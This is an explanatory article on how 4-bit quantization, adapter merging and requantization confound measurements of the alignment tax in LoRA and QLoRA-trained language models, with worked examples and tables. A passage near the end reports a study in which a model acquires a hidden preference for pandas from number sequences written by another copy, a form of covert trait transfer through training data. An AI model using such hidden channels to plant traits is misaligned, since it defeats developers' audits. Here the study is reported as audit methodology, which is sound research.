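# Numerical precision as a confounder in measuring the alignment tax of adapter-trained models

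## Background: the alignment tax, adapters and 4-bit models

Alignment training makes a language model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It can also make the model worse at other things, such as mathematics or reading comprehension, and researchers call that loss the alignment tax. They measure it by taking the score of the model before alignment training, known as the baseline, and subtracting the aligned model's score on the same capability test, so a positive result means a loss.

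The subtraction isolates the effect of training only if the two models differ in no other way. They can easily differ in numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights. A team with little hardware may train a small add-on, called an adapter, on a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, but take the baseline's score from the original 16-bit model. Precision is then a confounder, because compression alone changes some answers and the damage it causes can be mistaken for damage from alignment. If the baseline is compressed and the trained model is not, the comparison can hide a real tax.

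### The alignment tax

The term "alignment tax" was in use by 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a general concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first tested the idea without changing any weights, by putting fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each question. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with this prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. But the formatting of the Lambada questions changed scores much more than the prompt did, so even these early measurements were sensitive to factors other than alignment.

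Later papers usually cite Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) for the term "alignment tax". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, they trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for further training. Human raters preferred the trained model's answers, but scores fell on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and on French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these drops. The model trained this way beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but trailed it on the other three. Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers might not adopt an alignment technique with a high tax.

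The definition has since become explicit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

where Φ is the score on a set of tests D, θ_pre stands for the weights before safety training and θ_safe for the weights after it. They trace one part of the tax to safety updates that interfere with directions in the weights on which general skills depend. They also name other possible contributors, among them data curation, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. Numerical precision is absent from their list, although a change of precision alters Φ too.

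Reported alignment taxes range from severe to nil. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a thousand safety examples. Training on short, flat refusals cut its average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.40% to 32.49%, a loss so large that numerical precision is not much of a concern. Training on examples with written-out reasoning cut accuracy only to 56.31%, but the model then gave harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful test questions, compared with 0.8% after training on flat refusals.

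When the measured loss is small, a shift of a point from some other source can decide whether a team reports a tax, no tax or a bonus. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and measured losses between 0.08 and 1.77 points, depending on which slice of the preference data was used. *MAPES* (2026), which presents a pipeline for aligning a model to several values at once, reports no large loss on GSM8K (school mathematics) or GPQA (graduate-level science), and attributes part of an unusually large GSM8K gain to better answer formatting.

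Some papers now use the term for losses other than accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) includes lost calibration, meaning that a model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, instruction tuning barely changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, from 43.6% to 43.1%, but raised its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.06 to 0.45. Gemma-3-4B became more accurate, yet its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.64. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses the term for lost variety. When Liu sampled ten answers per question, all ten amounted to the same answer on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the aligned version. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also counts extra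 development cost and delayed deployment as taxes. Without a qualifier, the term still normally means a lower capability score.

### LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies the numbers passing through a layer. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it. The layer then behaves as if its weights were

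W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and the constant α scales the update. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect on the model before the first training step.

The savings come mainly from the optimizer, which keeps extra running values in memory for each weight it trains. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and a saved checkpoint shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes at rank 4.

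*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls LoRA the standard approach to fine-tuning large models. It is especially useful for RLHF, which has to hold several models in memory at once. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) used LoRA to run the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF for a 7-billion-parameter model on two A100 GPUs, where full fine-tuning needed eight. The LoRA run trained about 0.2% of the parameters. Automated judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 47.5% of the time, against 46.7% for a published model with full fine-tuning. By 2026, using LoRA in alignment research was routine. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares six preference-training algorithms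 and uses LoRA in all six runs.

There is also evidence that adapters lower the tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the flat-refusal training of Huang and colleagues on three smaller reasoning models. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but weakened their reasoning, whereas LoRA made them about as safe and kept reasoning close to its original level, even at rank 1. They explain this by proposing that safe behavior depends on a few directions in the weights, while full fine-tuning disturbs many more. LoRA's advantage disappeared when they safety-trained an ordinary instruction-tuned model and tried to preserve its instruction following. Still, if the true tax of an adapter is often small, even a modest error from another source could exceed it.

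### QLoRA and the NF4 format

LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters but doesn't shrink the frozen weights. At 16 bits each, the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take up 130 gigabytes. QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead. Full 16-bit fine-tuning of a model this size needs more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, while QLoRA can fine-tune it on a single 48-gigabyte GPU.

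Graphics chips do not multiply directly in this 4-bit format, so the software expands each layer's stored weights to a 16-bit format before multiplying the input by them. It then adds the adapter's contribution, which it computes in 16 bits throughout. During training, the error signal passes back through the expanded weights, but the optimizer updates only A and B. Training therefore fits the adapter to the rounded weights, and the resulting model is the 4-bit base plus the adapter.

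Dettmers and colleagues found that adapter training works about as well on a 4-bit base as on a 16-bit one. Averaged over eight fine-tuning runs of LLaMA models, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was 53.1% with the 4-bit base and 53.0% with the 16-bit one. They describe fine-tuning as recovering performance that 4-bit compression would otherwise lose. This complicates measuring an alignment tax, because the same adapter matrices may be repairing rounding damage while they change the model's behavior.

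The 4-bit format is called NF4, for NormalFloat. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, and NF4 uses these (here to four decimals):

−1, −0.6962, −0.5251, −0.3949, −0.2844, −0.1848, −0.0911, 0, 0.0796, 0.1609, 0.2461, 0.3379, 0.4407, 0.5626, 0.7230, 1

The levels crowd together near zero because trained weights do, roughly in a normal distribution, and the design aims to give each level an equal share of the weights. To fit real weights into the range from −1 to 1, the quantizer cuts each matrix into blocks of 64 and divides every weight by the largest absolute value in its block. It keeps that value as the block's scale. (QLoRA then rounds the scales to 8 bits too, which reduces their cost from 0.5 to about 0.13 bits per weight.)

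If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, the quantizer divides a weight of 0.030 by 0.08 to get 0.375. The nearest levels are 0.3379 and 0.4407, and 0.3379 is closer, so the quantizer stores the 4-bit code for that level. When the layer runs, the software looks up 0.3379 and multiplies it by 0.08, which gives about 0.0270, a tenth less than the original weight. Every other weight in the block between roughly 0.0234 and 0.0311 also comes back as about 0.0270.

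The restored value also depends on the other weights in the block. If the block contained an outlier of 0.16, the same weight of 0.030 would scale to 0.1875, round to 0.1609 and be restored as 0.0257. Blocks have only 64 weights so that an outlier can worsen the rounding of only 63 others.

### bf16, merging and requantization

The 16-bit format is usually bf16, or bfloat16. Developers release most open models in this format. It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. An implied leading 1 brings the fraction to eight significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits. Near 0.030, bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so the weight from the example is stored as 0.03003. This error is about a hundred times smaller than NF4's.

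A team can run the adapter as separate matrices or merge it by adding (α/r)BA to the base weights once and saving the sum as an ordinary model. Hu and colleagues note in the original LoRA paper that a merged model runs as fast as one that never had an adapter. With QLoRA, the team can merge into either the 4-bit weights used in training or the original bf16 weights, and the two merged models can score differently. Suppose the adapter adds 0.0005 to the weight in the example. During training, the layer used 0.0270 + 0.0005 = 0.0275. Merging into the original bf16 weights gives 0.0305, a value the adapter never worked with in training.

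Many teams then quantize the merged model again so that people can run it on modest hardware. Common formats for these releases are GGUF (the file format of the llama.cpp program), GPTQ and AWQ (methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding) and NVFP4 (Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format). Requantization rounds the adapter's contribution along with everything else. If the merged weight of 0.0305 is converted back to NF4 with the same scale, it becomes 0.0270, the value the base weight had in NF4, so the update is lost. An update of 0.0012 would move the weight just past the rounding boundary, and it would become 0.0353, a change nearly seven times as large as the update itself. These errors partly cancel when a layer sums over thousands of weights, so the error in a single weight is a poor guide to the effect on a test score.

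### A comparison that goes wrong

Suppose a team wants a safer version of an open model. The team loads the model in NF4 and trains a LoRA adapter on refusals and preference pairs. The adapted model, still on the 4-bit base, scores 65.5% on a knowledge test. For the baseline, the team uses the 68.0% listed on the developer's model card, which was measured in bf16, and reports an alignment tax of 2.5 points.

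The numbers are invented, but they show why the team's two figures can't separate the effect of training from the effect of rounding. If the team had also scored the 4-bit base without the adapter, it might have found 66.6%, in which case rounding would account for 1.4 points of the loss and training for 1.1. It might equally have found 65.0%, in which case training raised the score by half a point and the reported tax came entirely from rounding. If the team had instead merged the adapter into the bf16 weights and compared that model with a 4-bit baseline, the extra precision could have hidden a real loss. The card's 68.0% also comes from the developer's own prompts and scoring software, which may differ from the team's.

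## Deciding which difference to measure

The team in the example could have scored more than two models. A single QLoRA run can leave a developer with seven versions, counting the untrained ones, and the size of the alignment tax depends on which two the developer compares.

### The versions one run can yield

In the table below, W is the original 16-bit weights and Δ is the adapter's update, (α/r)BA. Q(W) is the 4-bit weights after dequantization, which expands them to 16 bits.

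| Version | Effective weights | Where it usually turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit base | W | The original developer's release and model card |
| 4-bit base | Q(W) | The frozen part of a QLoRA run |
| Adapter on the 4-bit base | Q(W) + Δ | Tests run straight after training |
| Adapter on the 16-bit base | W + Δ | Servers that load adapters while running |
| Merge into the original weights | W + Δ, rounded to bf16 | 16-bit releases |
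| Merge into dequantized weights | Q(W) + Δ, rounded to bf16 | 16-bit releases that stay close to the model in training |
| Requantized release | Either merge, rounded again to about 4 bits | GGUF, AWQ, GPTQ and NVFP4 files |

Merging an adapter into dequantized weights should give nearly the same model as running it on the 4-bit base, because the two differ only by a bf16 rounding step. The same step separates running the adapter on the 16-bit base from merging it into the original weights. But this rounding is not always harmless. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that only 3 of 51 checkpoints met a preset standard of agreement between merged and unmerged copies.

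The proper baseline for a merge into dequantized weights is the 4-bit base. The merged file has 16 bits per weight and is as large as the original model, but its weights still contain the 4-bit rounding error, because dequantizing does not restore the digits that rounding removed. Since both files are bf16, a developer could easily compare the merged model with the 16-bit base by mistake, and the measured difference would then include the rounding error as well as the effect of the adapter.

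Users sometimes lose track of which version of a model they have. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Efficiency low after adding the adapter_model.safetensors with base model*, antony-pk described an adapter that reached 95% accuracy on the 4-bit base it was trained on but did poorly on the full-precision base. In another thread, *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a user trying to merge an adapter worked out that what they had taken for the base model still contained the adapter, because the training software had modified the model in place. Anyone who scored that model as the untrained baseline would in effect be comparing the aligned model with itself and would find no tax. Loading a fresh copy of the base avoids this.

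### Splitting the gap into two effects

Four scores are enough to separate training from rounding. Call the baseline's scores B₁₆ and B₄ at the two precisions, and the aligned model's scores A₁₆ and A₄. Here A₄ is the adapter on the 4-bit base and A₁₆ is the merge into the original weights. With every difference written as a loss, so that a positive number means a lower score, the effects are:

Training effect at 4 bits = B₄ − A₄

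Training effect at 16 bits = B₁₆ − A₁₆

Precision effect on the base = B₁₆ − B₄

The usual mistake is to subtract A₄ from B₁₆. Adding and subtracting B₄ shows what that gap contains:

B₁₆ − A₄ = (B₄ − A₄) + (B₁₆ − B₄)

The mismatched gap is therefore the training effect at 4 bits plus the precision effect on the base model. This identity holds for any four scores, regardless of how quantization works.

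Suppose a team has all four scores on one test. These numbers are invented:

| | Baseline | Aligned model | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 65.0 | 64.1 | 0.9 |
| 4-bit | 63.8 | 63.0 | 0.8 |
| Precision effect | 1.2 | 1.1 | |

If the team compares the 16-bit base with the adapter on the 4-bit base, it reports a tax of 2.0 points. Comparing models at the same precision gives less than half that, 0.8 points at 4 bits and 0.9 at 16. If the team instead compares the 4-bit base with the merged bf16 model, the tax is 63.8 − 64.1 = −0.3, so alignment training appears to have improved the model. Training actually lowered the score by 0.9 points at 16 bits, but the 4-bit base had lost 1.2 points to rounding and the merged model hadn't.

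The two training effects in the table differ slightly, and the difference between them is the interaction:

Interaction = (B₄ − A₄) − (B₁₆ − A₁₆) = (A₁₆ − A₄) − (B₁₆ − B₄)

In the example, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The second form of the equation gives the same number from the precision effects, 1.1 − 1.2. A negative value means that moving to 4 bits degrades the aligned model less than the baseline. If the interaction were zero, both matched comparisons would give the same tax, and the developer could use whichever was cheaper to run. There is no reason to assume it is zero. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), for instance, the damage from 3-bit quantization to the open model SmolLM3 shrank during fine-tuning and preference training.

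The interaction also means that there is no single correct way to divide the 2.0 points between precision and training. If the move to 4 bits comes first, precision accounts for 1.2 points and training for 0.8, and if training comes first, precision accounts for 1.1 and training for 0.9. The order hardly matters when the interaction is a tenth of a point, but when it is several points, a report should give both training effects rather than their average.

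A team that has only the mismatched gap has to score the 4-bit base to correct it, because the precision effect must come from the same base model, test and quantizer. An effect taken from the literature can give the wrong tax. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), for example, reports that NF4 lowered the scores of 7-billion-parameter models by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Subtracting that range from the mismatched gap of 2.0 would leave a tax of 1.2 to 1.6, well above the true 0.8.

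Measuring in points can also mislead when quantization does heavy damage. Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%, and training removes a tenth of a model's margin above guessing. A 16-bit model would fall from 65% to 61%. If quantization had already cut the baseline to 45%, the same training would lower it only to 43%. The interaction is −2 points, although training did the same proportional damage both times. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) handles a related problem by dividing each effect by the room left for change, arguing that quantization moves the baseline and so makes raw differences incomparable across bit-widths. The adjustment would be negligible for the small losses in the four-score example.

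### Which pairs people compare

The next table lists the common pairs. The direction given for each bias holds if quantization lowers the baseline's score, which it usually does but may not on a particular test.

| Baseline | Aligned model | What the difference contains | Bias in the tax | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit base | Adapter on the 4-bit base | Training effect at 4 bits plus precision effect | Too high | 2.0 |
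| 16-bit base | Merge into dequantized weights | Nearly the same, though both files are 16-bit | Too high | Not scored |
| 16-bit base | Requantized release | Training effect in the release format plus precision effect | Too high | Not scored |
| 4-bit base | Merge into the original weights | Training effect at 16 bits minus precision effect | Too low, possibly a false gain | −0.3 |
| 4-bit base | Adapter on the 4-bit base | Training effect at 4 bits | None from precision | 0.8 |
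| 16-bit base | Merge into the original weights | Training effect at 16 bits | None from precision | 0.9 |
| Base in the release format | Requantized release | Training effect that survives in the release | None from precision | Not scored |

Another common pair consists of a tuned model and a quantized copy of it, with no untrained model. *Compression Through a Context Lens* (2026), a study of Arabic legal models, merges each adapter into a bf16 checkpoint and uses that as the reference for the checkpoint's 8-bit and 4-bit copies. This is a sound way to measure how much performance the tuned model loses to quantization, but it doesn't measure how much was lost in tuning.

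The original QLoRA paper probably contains an instance of the first row. Its table of MMLU scores lists untuned LLaMA models and models trained with QLoRA on eight datasets, but no untuned 4-bit model. One dataset was HH-RLHF, which records human preferences between chatbot answers. Dettmers and colleagues trained only on the preferred answers. The 65-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset scored 60.1%, against 63.4% for the untuned model. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced the base model, reports the same 63.4%, so the baseline is very likely the 16-bit original. The 3.3-point gap includes a precision effect of unknown size, so it can't be read as an alignment tax alone.

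Comparisons among the trained models in that table are more reliable, because all of them went through the same NF4 training. The 65-billion-parameter model trained on FLAN v2, a large set of instructions and answers, scored 63.9%, which is 3.8 points above the HH-RLHF model. Both adapters were trained on the same rounded base, so rounding can't easily explain the gap. The choice of data evidently mattered a good deal, though we can't tell from the table how much either dataset lowered the score relative to no training.

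A mismatched baseline can understate a gain as well as overstate a loss. *QA-LoRA* (2023), which proposes a way of training adapters that merge cleanly into 4-bit weights, reports averages over seven common-sense tests for LLaMA-7B. The 16-bit base scored 58.3% and a QLoRA model requantized with GPTQ scored 59.8%, an apparent gain of 1.5 points. The base quantized with the same GPTQ settings scored 57.0%, so the matched gain was 2.8 points. The paper's MMLU results for Llama 2 include only a 16-bit baseline. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter base scored 55.3%, and its 4-bit version trained on Alpaca, a set of instruction-following examples, scored 51.7%. A reader can't tell how much of that 3.6-point loss came from training on Alpaca and how much from 4-bit storage.

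Wu, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, compared more of the versions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics, so the training raised scores, but the arithmetic is the same. On GSM8K, the 16-bit base scored 56.94%, the 4-bit base 49.13% and the adapter on the 4-bit base 65.05%. The adapter therefore gained 8.11 points over the 16-bit base and 15.92 over the 4-bit base. The second gain is nearly twice as large because it includes recovering the 7.81 points lost to quantization.

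When Wu and Lin's group merged the adapter and requantized the result, the score fell back to 49.13%, the same as the untrained 4-bit base. This file's "tax" is 7.81 points against the 16-bit base, all of it from precision, and zero against the 4-bit base, but only because requantization had undone the training. The same thing happened to instruction following, which is closer to what alignment training aims at. In a separate run trained on instruction data, an automated judge preferred the unmerged model's answers to those of the 16-bit base 68.26% of the time. This fell to 36.20% after requantization, against 35.94% for the untrained 4-bit base. A tax near zero in a requantized file is therefore a good result only if the file also passes the safety tests that the training was meant to help with.

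### What the training did, and what users lose

Two different questions can sit behind a request for "the alignment tax", and each has a legitimate answer.

A developer who wants to know what the training did to the model needs a matched comparison, in which only the adapter changes. If the two models share a base, a precision and a scoring setup, the developer can attribute the remaining difference to the training run, within the noise of the test. Matched comparisons also let the developer compare datasets or training methods. For a QLoRA model, the natural pair is the 4-bit base with and without its adapter, because training fitted the adapter to those weights. If the developer intends to release the merged bf16 model, the 16-bit pair is the relevant one.

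Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow this practice in *Scale-QLoRA*, a study of merging adapters into 4-bit models. They score the untrained 4-bit checkpoint on the same test setup as the trained models, and always take merged and unmerged scores from the same serving software. The baseline scores show that several badly merged models had fallen back almost to their accuracy before training. The merged and unmerged scores alone would show that accuracy had dropped, but not that most of the gain from training had been lost.

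Comparing a matched pair still measures every effect of the training run, some of which may have little to do with alignment. For example, any rounding damage that the adapter repairs offsets part of the tax at 4 bits. One way to separate such effects from those of alignment is to train a control adapter on neutral data, with the same settings and number of steps, and use that model as the baseline. Masud and Shefa (2026) used this kind of control in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, a study of hidden preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a copy of the model instructed to love pandas, and trained the controls on sequences from a copy without those instructions. They then put both through the same quantizers. For a developer measuring an alignment tax, this control would require one extra training run, which is worthwhile mainly when the 4-bit and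 16-bit training effects disagree.

Users, by contrast, want to know how much worse the released file is than the model they would otherwise run. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) argue that people typically run the quantized release because it needs less memory and fewer GPUs, and that testing the unmerged adapter means testing a different model. When they merged a small adapter into an official release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, the merge erased 93% of the update. They argue from cost and give no survey of what people run, but few would dispute that a score published with a file should describe that file.

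The results of Masud and Shefa are a stronger reason to test that file. At 16 bits, their panda-trained models named the panda as their favorite animal with a probability of 53–56%, against 17% for the controls. After NF4 quantization, the trained models fell to 28–30%, while the controls stayed at 18%. Another 4-bit quantizer, HQQ, made rounding errors of almost the same size but raised the preference to 61–67%. A 16-bit test would therefore have overstated the preference in the NF4 models and understated it in the HQQ models, and the controls shifted too little to reveal the error. The experiment covers one harmless preference in one model, and it measures the probability of an answer, not a capability. When the training text mentioned pandas openly, the preference barely changed with either quantizer. Ordinary alignment data also shows openly the behavior it is meant to teach, so this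 smaller effect is probably the better guide to it, although the openly trained models also had smaller changes to their weights.

For users, the right baseline is the model they would otherwise run. If the release performs like the adapter on the 4-bit base in the invented example, someone whose hardware can only hold a 4-bit model loses 0.8 points, and the comparison is matched because they would otherwise run the 4-bit base. Someone who now runs the 16-bit base would lose 2.0 points by switching. This second figure correctly answers that person's question, but it compares models at different precisions, so it would be wrong to report it as the alignment tax. "Deployed effect" is a better name, and the report should state both the release format and the baseline.

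The deployed total is the right measure for deciding whether to ship a particular file. If the file performs badly, a small training effect doesn't justify releasing it. Some would go further and say that only the total matters, because a user who gets a wrong answer doesn't care whether rounding or refusal training caused it, and splitting the total may look like an excuse for the alignment team.

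But the developer can't tell from the total what to fix. If a loss of 2.0 points consists of 1.8 from training and 0.2 from precision, the developer might change the training data or mix in ordinary text, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If the proportions are reversed, that work could recover little, and a better quantizer or a few more bits per weight would help more. A team that attributes 1.2 points of rounding damage to safety training also gives other developers a reason to skip the training, even though skipping it would leave the rounding damage in place.

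Splitting the gap also takes little extra work. A team that has published a gap between models at different precisions usually lacks only the score of the 4-bit base without the adapter, which it can get with one more evaluation and no training.

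## Measuring what quantization costs on its own

Rounding a model to 4 bits can lower its score by anything from nothing to tens of points, depending on the model, the format and the test, and further training can change the size of that drop. A team that doesn't test the 4-bit base has to guess its score, and it can't safely assume that a good 4-bit format has no effect or that the drop will be about the same as one measured in another paper.

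### What QLoRA's parity result compared

The 2023 QLoRA paper is the obvious evidence for the first assumption. Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters for LLaMA models of four sizes on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and FLAN v2. They repeated each run with the frozen base in bf16, NF4 and FP4, an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format. The table below gives each model's MMLU accuracy when trained on a bf16 base, and the difference in points when the base was in each 4-bit format.

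| Model size | Training data | bf16 base | NF4 base | FP4 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Alpaca | 38.4% | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| 7B | FLAN v2 | 45.6% | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| 13B | Alpaca | 47.2% | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 13B | FLAN v2 | 50.6% | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 33B | Alpaca | 57.7% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 33B | FLAN v2 | 60.5% | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| 65B | Alpaca | 61.8% | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 65B | FLAN v2 | 62.5% | +1.4 | +0.8 |

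On average, NF4 matched bf16, while FP4 scored almost a point lower. Individual NF4 runs, however, scored between 1.3 points below and 1.4 points above their bf16 counterparts.

Every model in this table has an adapter, so the experiment compares trained models with each other and includes no score for either base before training. Dettmers and colleagues accepted that an untrained 4-bit base does worse.

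Suppose the 16-bit base scores 50.0 and the 4-bit base 48.5, and both reach 53.0 after training. The adapter gained 3.0 points on the 16-bit base and 4.5 on the 4-bit base. Equal final scores are compatible with a precision effect of any size on the base, as long as the interaction between precision and training cancels it.

The mismatched comparison is reasonable if an adapter trained at 4 bits scores the same as one trained at 16 bits. Comparing the 4-bit adapter with the 16-bit base then gives the tax that 16-bit training would have produced, which may be what the team wanted to know. But the scores must match on the team's own data and tests. Alpaca and FLAN v2 contain a broad mix of instructions and questions, so training on them had a good chance of repairing the skills that MMLU measures. Training on a few thousand refusals might not repair arithmetic skills damaged by quantization.

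With the right data, very little training is needed to repair rounding damage. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) located the first wrong step in the solutions of 4-bit models, built preference pairs to target those errors and trained on them with DPO. Training on as few as 332 examples, for three to five minutes on one GPU, brought mathematical accuracy back toward the 16-bit level. Ordinary preference data would probably repair less, because it doesn't target the quantized models' own mistakes. But DPO is also a common alignment method, so a team that runs it on a 4-bit base could see a gain in mathematics that comes partly from repairing rounding damage.

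### Losses by format and task

Quantizing a model to 4 bits lowers its scores on knowledge tests modestly. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, quantized five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and scored them on MMLU. The 4-bit mode of bitsandbytes, the library behind QLoRA, lowered scores by 0.78 to 2.07 points, GPTQ by 0.14 to 1.71, and AWQ by 0.15 to 1.00. In the 8-bit mode of bitsandbytes, no model lost more than 0.55 points. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets dLLMs*, found that 4-bit quantization lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 1.0 points for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right.

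Quantization losses of a point or two matter because many alignment taxes are no larger. The taxes that Kim, Lian and colleagues measured for DPO ran from 0.08 to 1.77 points, almost the same range as the 4-bit losses on MMLU.

Quantization lowers mathematics scores more, especially in small models. The next table gives losses in points, calculated from the scores Li and colleagues report for instruction-tuned models. A negative number is a gain. SmoothQuant stores both the weights and the numbers passing between layers in 8 bits.

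| Model | Test | 16-bit score | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | SmoothQuant, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 79.98 | 0.45 | 1.13 | −0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 50.72 | 4.28 | 4.68 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 87.04 | 0.54 | 1.90 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 72.48 | 2.64 | 2.88 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 68.23 | 7.12 | 8.34 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 43.74 | 18.14 | 12.54 | 0.22 |
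| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 43.37 | 16.30 | 16.76 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | 23.98 | 15.96 | 16.74 | −0.02 |

Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K score by at most about a point, but the same files lost more than four points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Testing only on GSM8K would therefore understate the loss from quantization.

Quoted losses are sometimes relative, which makes them look larger than they do in percentage points. The abstract of *Quantization Meets Reasoning* mentions drops of up to 69.81%, which is the fall from 23.98% to 7.24% in the last row, or 16.74 points. Some relative losses reach 100% on AIME, a set of very hard problems. The AIME scores move in steps of 1.11 points, which implies 90 problems, so a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that fell from 3.33% to zero went from solving three problems to solving none.

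Letting a model reason for longer doesn't seem to make up for the accuracy it loses to quantization. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a 4-bit GPTQ version of the reasoning model L1 did significantly worse than the original on AIME, GPQA and questions from the LSAT (the US law-school entrance exam), however long it reasoned. The researchers used only 8-bit models for the rest of the study.

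Losses on code are harder to measure. 4-bit GPTQ lowered the LLaDA base model's average score on HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of short Python programs, by 2.1 points, and the instruction-tuned version's by 2.4. Lin and colleagues put the standard deviation on HumanEval at about 3%, so losses of this size could be noise.

The largest losses come with long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on three benchmarks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and on two that ask for long answers. Averaged over models and tasks, the losses were:

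| Format | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| FP8 | 0.2 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 0.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 1.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 2.7 |
| NF4 | 6.9 |

NF4 did worst, but its average loss of 6.9 points describes few of the individual models well. On ONERULER, which asks models to find facts hidden in long texts in 26 languages, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points under NF4, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Across tasks, Llama-3.1 70B lost 32 points, which would account for most of the five-model average by itself. A team that subtracted 6.9 points as a standard correction for NF4 would be far off for either model.

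Even 8-bit quantization had a few bad results. FP8 lowered scores by 1.8 points on a test of writing stories under many constraints. The 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on NoCHA, which tests how well models judge claims about whole novels.

Some of the damage from quantization also looks like a side effect of safety training. When Mekala and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 70B for short biographies, 29% of its answers at 16 bits contained no checkable claim. Quantizing the model to NF4 raised the share to 52%, without any training to make it more cautious. A team that trained a safety adapter on the NF4 model and compared the result with the 16-bit original could easily blame the adapter for the increase.

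### Answers that change without moving the score

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. Dutta and colleagues therefore propose reporting the flip rate alongside accuracy. The flip rate is the share of items that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the model is compressed. It excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, and counting them would raise the rate on MMLU by about 43%.

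With 4-bit GPTQ, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model lost only 0.14 points on MMLU, but 6.49% of its answers flipped. The flip rate is losses plus gains and the change in score is losses minus gains, so we can work out both. Of every 1,000 questions, about 33 went from right to wrong and about 32 went from wrong to right. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) expresses the relation as

quantized score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N

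where V is the number of flips, f is the share of them that are gains and N is the number of items. When f is close to one half, V can be large without moving the score.

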